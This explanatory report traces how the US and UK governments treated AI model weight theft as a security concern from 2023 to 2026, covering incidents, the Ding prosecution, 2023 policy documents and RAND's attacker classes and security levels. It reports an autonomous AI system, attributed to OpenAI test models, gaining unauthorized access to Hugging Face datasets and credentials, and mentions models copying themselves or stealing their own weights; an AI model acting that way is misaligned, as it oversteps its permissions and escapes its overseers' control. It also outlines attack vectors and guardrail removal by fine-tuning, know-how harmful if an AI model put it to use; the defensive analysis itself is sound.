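# Model weight security as a US and UK government priority, 2023–2026

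## What model weights are and why a state would steal them

Model weight security is the protection of an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, against unauthorized copying. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips and software can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge. Between 2023 and 2026, the American and British governments came to treat the theft of weights by foreign states as a national security concern. They worried mainly about frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

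This report refers to several organizations repeatedly. RAND is a nonprofit American research institute that in 2024 proposed a five-level scale for rating a developer's defenses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, has an AI Security Center to protect AI systems from foreign threats. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The weights belong to private companies, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google and Meta, so neither government can secure them just by instructing its own staff.

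### From a training run to a file

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and produces a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by and adds. They start as random values, so the first predictions are worthless. In training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across enormous amounts of text, using thousands of chips. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and of requests it should refuse, which changes the same weights. After that, the weights stay fixed while the developer uses the model to answer customers, which engineers call inference.

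Training a model is expensive, but running it (inference) is comparatively cheap. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for one year) and a rumor that the training data exceeded 10 terabytes. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures cover models of 2023 and 2024 and exclude salaries and infrastructure, but the gap between training and running costs makes the weights attractive to steal. The weights already contain the results of the chips, data and algorithmic improvements used in training, so a thief would not have to repeat it.

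The file is also small enough to move. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the transfer takes twice as long.

RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice or block than a short document. If a developer caps all traffic out of the machines that hold the weights at 1 megabit per second, copying out a terabyte takes about 93 days instead of thirteen minutes. The cap still lets ordinary text through, at roughly 30,000 tokens per second. The developer cannot simply disconnect the machines, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours.

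### What a thief gains and still lacks

A state that steals a model's weights gets its capability without paying for it. It also escapes the developer's control, because the developer can't ban someone who runs the model on their own hardware. When customers use a closed model, one that runs only on the developer's systems, the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

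Refusals trained into a model also do little to stop someone who has stolen it, because they are patterns in the weights that further training can undo. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the 2024 study, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that once the weights are stolen, monitoring no longer applies, fine-tuning removes the guardrails, and almost nothing is left to stop abuse.

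The thief still needs the model's architecture, people who can deploy a large model, and chips. Nevo regards these as minor next to the cost of producing the weights. The architecture is the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit, and a thief may be able to work out much of it from the structure of the weights. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the period, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. A criminal group could rent that many, but a government that wanted the model to serve a whole economy would need data centers full of them.

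The half-cent figure probably understates how large this last obstacle has since become. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that governments launched at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes how developers now get better results by letting a model use more computing power at inference to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A thief who wants those results has to pay for that computing power too.

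Stolen weights also become outdated as the developer trains newer models. Nevo says how much this matters depends on what the weights are used for. It matters if a state wants to keep pace economically, although a theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model for a terrible act, the stolen copy is just as dangerous after the developer trains a better one a few months later.

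The closer freely available models come to the frontier, the less a state also gains by stealing weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some advanced closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Published models reduce the value of theft least when the target is a model that its developer withholds because of what it can do, which is also the kind of model whose theft would worry a government most.

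### Theft and the things people confuse with it

Weight theft here means copying the file without authorization. The thief may be an outsider or an employee. Nevo illustrates the insider problem with a hypothetical company that lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each is trustworthy. If the 50 cases are independent, the chance that all of them are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is not a measurement, but the calculation shows why a developer would want very few people to have full read access.

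In a leak, a partner, customer or researcher with legitimate access to the weights passes them on. In an open release, the developer chooses to publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Either way, the weights end up public. RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value, and no one can recall the copies. Many companies favor open release, and more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit it.

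Distillation reproduces some of a model's capability without a break-in or access to the weights. The copier asks the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers.

A thief could also take know-how, such as source code, chip designs and training methods, but would still need the computing power to train a model. Know-how is much harder to protect than weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people need to know it than need to read the whole weight file, which most work with a model does not require. A cap on outgoing traffic makes a terabyte of weights much harder to steal, but it does not protect know-how.

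### The public record

News coverage up to mid-November 2026 shows no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights by a state. A theft could still have happened, because spies hide their work and victims do not always find out. Nevo cites the SolarWinds operation as an example. It began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers broke into the update mechanism of SolarWinds, a software supplier, and used it to plant backdoors at 18,000 organizations. They then chose more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and several other US departments. They went undetected for about 14 months, and much of what they copied is still not publicly known. With that much time, a thief could copy model weights even over a slow connection.

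RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press coverage of two leaks, neither of which was an espionage case. In March 2023, copies of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with researchers, spread online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came near GPT-4 in performance.

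The intrusions of 2026 mostly reached things other than model weights. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started with a malicious image on a public developer forum and reached the internal code repository, spending less than $3,000 on AI services. This was security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. A rival would also want private code, which is know-how rather than weights.

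In October, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup only months old, reported that its AI agents had found ways to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages about its most advanced models in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said that no one had reached customers' conversations, its code or its weights. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also said that the researchers had spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software before they turned to its suppliers' products.

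Both sides have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the danger to national security. An unnamed Trump administration official still took the report seriously, reasoning that if a brand-new company could get in, Chinese organizations could too without much difficulty. That goes further than the evidence, because access to sales software does not give access to the weights. But the testers were working under the rules of a reward program, whereas a spy with access to internal messages could use them to learn who can access the weights.

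Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had gained unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributes the intrusion to models that OpenAI was testing.

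The closest thing to a theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The company investigated a breach in early October and found that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruders had affected what it called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. The intruders therefore seem to have reached weights, but these belonged to customers' partly trained models, not to a frontier developer's. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider trade in which criminals steal credentials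 for AI services and resell the access, leaving the victim with the bill. That trade does not require weights. A second breach followed on October 23 and 24, through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

The prosecution that officials and commentators cite most often, that of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, also concerns know-how. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software of its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account; prosecutors' counts range from more than 500 to more than 1,000. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A company could use these files to build the kind of data center that produces weights, but it would not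 have Google's models.

Meanwhile, a Chinese startup, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Zhisuan claimed in a document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China.

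In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding, at the time of the copying, knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for the offense, and the defense had sought three months of home confinement.

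The best-known case of AI theft on behalf of China is therefore, for now, a case of theft from Google, with no surviving finding that Ding meant to help a state. The executive branch still treats the case as a matter between states. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

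## 2023: theft of weights enters American and British policy

By the summer of 2023, senior American officials were warning publicly that foreign states might steal AI models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, names two of them: Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace. Both said that adversaries such as China might take leading companies' models to get ahead. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed the leading AI companies on cybersecurity for this reason.

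Between July and November, the American and British governments issued four documents that dealt with protecting model weights, and RAND published an interim study on the subject. Only one of the four, an American executive order, imposed a legal duty on developers, which was a duty to report.

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a program for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release.

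Insider theft and leaks had already hit two of the signatories, Google in the Ding case and Meta with LLaMA.

The insider program had to match the protections each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard depended on the company's own practice. A company that protected its source code poorly could protect its weights equally poorly and still meet the commitment.

The pledge covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then released. The White House listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the models to be exceeded, so the pledge did not cover GPT-4's own weights. Read literally, a company whose models never passed that bar had promised nothing about weights. Eight more companies signed up on September 12. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the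 White House called weights the most essential part of an AI system.

The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance. It described them as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. Ee and O'Brien doubted how much force the commitments would have without legislation. They also noted that the companies had left open when a developer should deliberately publish weights. Meta, which had released some of its most advanced models, differed from most of the other companies on this question.

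Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

### Britain's menu for the Bletchley summit

Britain was due to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, and it asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. On October 27 the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what those policies might contain. Six of the guide's nine processes, including weight security, came from areas that companies had already covered in the July commitments. The government called the list a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not mandating any combination of policies.

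The chapter on security lists eight practices. Most would suit any company with valuable assets: identifying those assets, checking suppliers, monitoring systems for unusual behavior, and planning for a breach. The advice on insiders is more specific. The government wanted boards to take responsibility for protective security, and it wanted everyone with access, including contractors, to be screened according to their role and monitored throughout their careers. It reasoned that recruiting an insider is an attractive way for an attacker to reach valuable material.

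The British paper also addressed theft at an earlier stage of development than the White House had. It recommended assessing a model's risks before training it, because a dangerous model can do harm if someone leaks or steals it, even if the developer never sells it. It warned that merely possessing some models might be dangerous if the developer could not keep the weights from bad actors. A developer might need security controls for such a model before its own staff could use it. The paper also advised companies to be ready to pause development if they lacked the protections they had promised for a given level of risk.

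The government wanted independent testers to have versions of a model without its safeguards, partly so they could see how it would behave if a thief removed them. But each copy that testers downloaded could also be stolen. The paper therefore suggested that testers work through an interface that prevents exfiltration, unless the developer could be sure that a downloaded copy would be safe. It also suggested that developers report security incidents and near misses to the authorities and tell security agencies directly what cybersecurity measures they use during development.

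OpenAI published its policies that month, repeating the July pledge almost word for word. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it added that it did not distribute the weights of such models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other outsiders could use its most capable models only through an interface. OpenAI thus disclosed that two companies held the weights, but not how well either guarded its copies.

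### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make developers report to the government. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the requirement on companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to.

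The order defines such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Someone who stole the model could remove those safeguards.

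Companies had to supply three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against "sophisticated threats"
- who owned the weights, who possessed them, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws

One company can possess weights that another owns, as OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft shows, so the government would have learned from the second item which companies it needed to worry about. The item did not oblige those companies to protect the weights, and a developer that kept them on an ordinary office server would have complied by reporting that.

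Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was housed in one data center, had fast connections between its machines, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 11.6 days, though real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their maximum speed.

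Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting rule would probably have missed a state that ran stolen weights on rented American chips, because stolen weights are already trained. A companion proposal, on checking the identity of foreigners who opened accounts through foreign resellers, might have caught more, because it applied regardless of what the customer did with the machines.

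Biden's executive order came closest to setting a security standard when it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to adapt its existing framework for secure software development to generative AI and dual-use models. The adapted framework would be guidance, and companies could meet the order's reporting requirement without following it.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148. The rescission removed the basis for the only legal duty on weights that either government created in 2023. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI includes some similar tasks, but the Congressional Research Service describes the order's oversight of models as voluntary.

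### Guidelines from 18 countries

On November 27 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on building AI systems securely. It wrote the advice with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including the NSA and the FBI but none from China.

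The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* cover everything that uses machine learning, and CISA (2023) stressed that they were for all types of AI system, "not just frontier models." With so wide an audience, the agencies gave weights only a few lines. They warned that an attacker may reproduce what a model does by acquiring its weights or by querying it through an application. To protect the weights, they recommended standard cybersecurity practice, with controls on access to the model and separate environments for sensitive code and data. To prevent copying through queries, they recommended controls on the interface that customers query.

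The agencies also told developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weight file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different string, so anyone who later loads the model can check that nobody has tampered with it. Hashing does not protect against copying, because a stolen file has the same hash as the original. The agencies also advised treating weight files from third parties as untrusted software, because they can hide code that runs when someone opens them.

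None of this was binding. The agencies offered the guidelines "as is" and told readers to weigh them against the threats they faced. That advice is reasonable for a firm adding a chatbot to its website, but a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants would need to know much more about what such a service can do. Britain kept the broad approach in a later voluntary code, which the UK Government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* applies to all AI technologies. Research aimed specifically at weights came with a separate program, described in the UK Government's *Secure AI infrastructure*.

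### Who wanted protection, and against what

Nakasone and Fick talked about losing a lead to China, but the governments' documents do not use that argument in their passages on weights. The British paper lists hostile states as one possible threat among several, and Biden's order mentions sophisticated threats without attributing them to anyone. When officials announced the November guidelines, they presented security as part of good engineering. In the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, said security should be a core requirement of development rather than "a postscript." She had warned in June that security is difficult to add to AI systems afterwards. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, linked the guidelines to protecting critical infrastructure.

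Misuse features more prominently in the texts. The British government worried that thieves would get models before developers had applied safeguards, and the first risk listed in the American definition of a dual-use model is that non-experts could obtain weapons. A criminal group could make either fear come true, although the strongest protections would matter most against a state.

Three of the four documents mention loss of control, but separately from weight security. The July commitments include red-team tests of whether a model can copy itself. Biden's order lists evasion of human control among the dangerous capabilities, and the British paper proposes tests for models that could copy themselves and run on other computers. A model that could do that might steal its own weights, but the passages on securing weights address only outsiders and employees.

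The companies had a commercial reason to agree, since the July text described weights as core intellectual property for their business. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also helped to shape the advice they would receive, contributing to the November guidelines alongside RAND.

In 2023, RAND made weight security a research subject of its own. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny wrote its interim report that autumn, according to the final version by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. VentureBeat reported that the researchers had identified about 40 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get at the weights. Such a list is a useful addition to the governments' documents because a developer can check which attacks it could stop.

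### How much security is enough

Neither government told developers how much security was enough. The White House asked for an "appropriately" secure environment, the British government for "proportionate" measures, and the NCSC and CISA for "appropriate" access controls. In his order, Biden asked what protections existed but set no minimum. The British paper said developers should consider what level of security a model warrants during development, but left the answer to them.

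Whether security is "appropriate" depends on the attacker. Defenses that keep out an ordinary criminal may not delay an intelligence service that has years to work and the means to recruit an employee. Without a named attacker, a company could truthfully say it had kept its promise even if a capable state could still steal the weights. An official reading the company's report under the executive order would have had no agreed standard to judge it by. RAND tried to supply one in 2024 with its five-level scale.

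## 2024: RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) asked how much security is enough, a question both governments had left open in 2023. Their answer depends on who is attacking. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimated each class's chance of success with each one. They described five levels of defense, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter for policymakers, introduced the study on May 30, 2024.

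In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that matched a model's safeguards to its capabilities. According to RAND, such policies often said which attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet include concrete plans to stop them. RAND offered its five security levels as a rough blueprint for those plans, and as a vocabulary that companies could share with officials.

### How RAND built the scale

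The study draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had previously worked at frontier AI organizations. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the information security industry, and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the experts had therefore worked for AI developers, which gave them the best knowledge of the systems but also an interest in how demanding the recommendations would be.

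The researchers also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. They listed an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. They also included a few advanced methods because several experts said that states had used them, but there was no public evidence of this, so readers cannot check those entries.

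The researchers estimated how feasible each attack was by asking the experts for scores, showing them provisional results, and then bringing them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The published scores are rough, rounded averages, and the researchers set aside an opinion only where documented cases contradicted it.

RAND used the scores to decide which defenses belonged in each level. For each attack, it found the lowest level whose attackers had more than a minimal chance of succeeding, and placed the defenses against that attack there. Protection against an armed break-in, for example, starts at SL4, because the experts thought an armed break-in very unlikely from anyone less capable than a state. The researchers then adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation, since some measures work only in combination.

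RAND limited the study to weights already judged worth protecting and to steps developers can take themselves, leaving out what governments could do. It also left out source code, training data and model architecture, though RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the framework to know-how.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by comparison with a team of a given size, budget and working time.

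| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
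| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

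The scale classifies individual operations rather than the organizations that run them. A skilled criminal group that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even though it could manage OC3 against a single target. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. To judge which class it faces, a developer therefore has to guess how much a state wants its model.

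The budgets understate what states can do, because a state that has already developed a hacking tool can reuse it against another target for very little. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a system's security by the cost of building an attack from scratch. If a way into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, the price might stop a small criminal group, but not an agency that already has one.

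The study cites a few publicly reported numbers to show how much states invest in cyber operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2023 the FBI's director implied that China employed more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. These numbers don't measure how much effort goes into targeting AI companies, but they suggest that a $10 million operation would be ordinary for such states.

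OC3 combines two dissimilar kinds of attacker, insiders and crime syndicates. An insider may have no money and little hacking skill, while a crime syndicate has money and skill but starts with no access. RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap. A company that can stop crime syndicates may therefore still be vulnerable to its own employees.

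### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Flaws in software, whether or not a fix exists |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceived staff, weak passwords, exposed keys |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws in the systems that check identity or encrypt data |
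| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Mistakes in setup, forgotten copies, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Weak machine learning software, copying a model through its outputs |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Disconnected networks, signals that leak from hardware, wiretaps |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Everything from planted devices to a military takeover |
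| Supply chain | 3 | Products, code and vendors that the developer relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted employees, pressure from investors |

The list of 38 vectors includes distillation as well as theft of the weight file. Twelve of the vectors involve physical access or the manipulation of people and organizations rather than hacking. For example, an investor might use a stake in a developer to demand access for someone else, which the developer's software engineers can do little to prevent.

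RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that a 5 means more than 80 percent. These four rows show how the scores rise:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws for which a fix already exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
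| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A company that installs software updates late gives even an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance of making some progress. Zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, require more skill or money. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC2 attacker could buy one of the cheapest with its whole budget, while an OC3 group could afford several. Attackers other than states have almost no chance of planting an employee. A capable intelligence service can train people for years before it has chosen a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications.

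States also have legal powers that criminals lack. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo describes Chinese regulations that require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report the software flaws they discover to the government. He says the government passes these flaws to its hacking units, so he expects China to hold dozens or hundreds of zero-days. An attacker with that many may get through a defense that could withstand two.

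The experts assumed an average technology company with only the basic defenses of SL1, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of losing the model. Each score also covers only one operation. If ten groups each scored a 1, with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

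The study is slightly inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use. Its table gives nine vectors a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. The number is eight in the accompanying text and about a dozen in the summary. The discrepancy does not affect the recommendations, but it is a reason not to treat the scores as precise.

Experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical break-ins, espionage and supply-chain attacks, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. So the estimates are weakest for the attackers that worried American and British officials most. But the experts increasingly agreed that the risk from insiders was serious and deserved much more effort.

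### SL1 and SL2: standard practice, done thoroughly

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark that lists the measures it considers the minimum for stopping that level's attackers. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 also requires everything in SL1 and SL2. The benchmarks cover training, research, the developer's own use of the model, service to customers over the internet, and copies that another organization runs on its own machines.

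SL1 should stop amateurs, but not more capable attackers. The developer keeps sensitive data inside the company, encrypts the weights as best it can, and installs updates reasonably often. Employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and have access only to what their work requires. A company gets much of this by renting machines from a large cloud provider and buying standard security products. RAND advises against building custom tools at this stage, because an inexperienced team is more likely to add flaws than to fix them. These measures slow work only slightly.

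SL2 should stop most attacks by individual professionals and most untargeted attacks by capable groups. The weights must stay on servers, not employees' laptops, and the company tracks every copy on its network. It logs sensitive actions, encrypts the weights whenever it transfers them, and gives staff physical security keys for logging in. Outsiders review its defenses, and it pays researchers who report flaws.

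Most of this is good practice at any technology company, and the experts largely agreed on both benchmarks. The hard part is doing it everywhere. Gathering the weights onto a few monitored machines matters most for what comes later, because a company can't control copies it has lost track of. RAND acknowledges that SL2 does not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

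### SL3: criminal groups and insiders

SL3 should stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. The developer has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a colleague's account or a zero-day, and so reduces the number of places where an attack could begin.

The developer cuts the number of people who can access the weights. They work through a restricted interface that lets them run or test the model but makes it hard to copy the weights. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer runs an insider threat program, monitors for unusual behavior both automatically and manually, and hires elite outside testers to attack its systems using inside knowledge of the design. It checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioning. Its general security has to match what the US government expects of contractors that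 hold sensitive but unclassified information.

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which is difficult to achieve. A senior engineer who can switch off several layers, or a state with many zero-days, might defeat them together.

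SL3 slows researchers down. Those who used to open the weight file and experiment with it now have to request access, wait for a colleague's approval and use whatever functions the interface offers. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some said that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Nevo and colleagues reply that a good interface eases the conflict, because many people can then use the model while very few can read the weights.

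### SL4: routine operations by states

SL4 should stop most of the operations that leading intelligence agencies routinely run. From this level up, the developer uses special hardware to enforce the key rules at the most critical points. It doesn't rely on software or general-purpose hardware there, because a state may know of flaws in them that nobody else has found.

A cap on outgoing data illustrates the change. An attacker who takes over a computer may be able to remove a limit set in its software. SL4 therefore calls for building the limit into the equipment that connects the weights to the outside, so that taking over the computer does not remove it. The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said they would not work and would seriously harm legitimate use.

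SL4 also introduces confidential computing. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing hardware keeps the weights encrypted or isolated during the calculation, even from the machine's operator. Many of the experts independently raised it as a strategic next step, and others agreed. In mid-2024 it was still too immature for everyday commercial use, though RAND thought it feasible in the near term.

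The demands on staff and suppliers grow too. Employees may not bring their own devices near the machines that hold the weights, and the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. It vets investors and others with influence over it. It also audits the low-level code in all its hardware, which is difficult. Nevo says in the interview that developers of other hardware often have this code audited, but that the code in AI chips usually isn't. Security staff need experience with intelligence agencies and enough authority to refuse other departments' requests for exceptions.

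RAND expected these measures to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than SL3 would, and said some developers might have to change how they set up their data centers. It gave no single completion date for the level, but it advised companies that needed to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, while they were still finishing the easier ones.

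### SL5: the top priorities of the strongest states

SL5 is for models that a leading state would spend up to $1 billion and several years trying to steal. Outside commercial service, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and even authorized staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who enters has an escort. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it uses mathematical proofs to check key components. It also protects executives and other people who handle sensitive material. The developer's security must be equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets.

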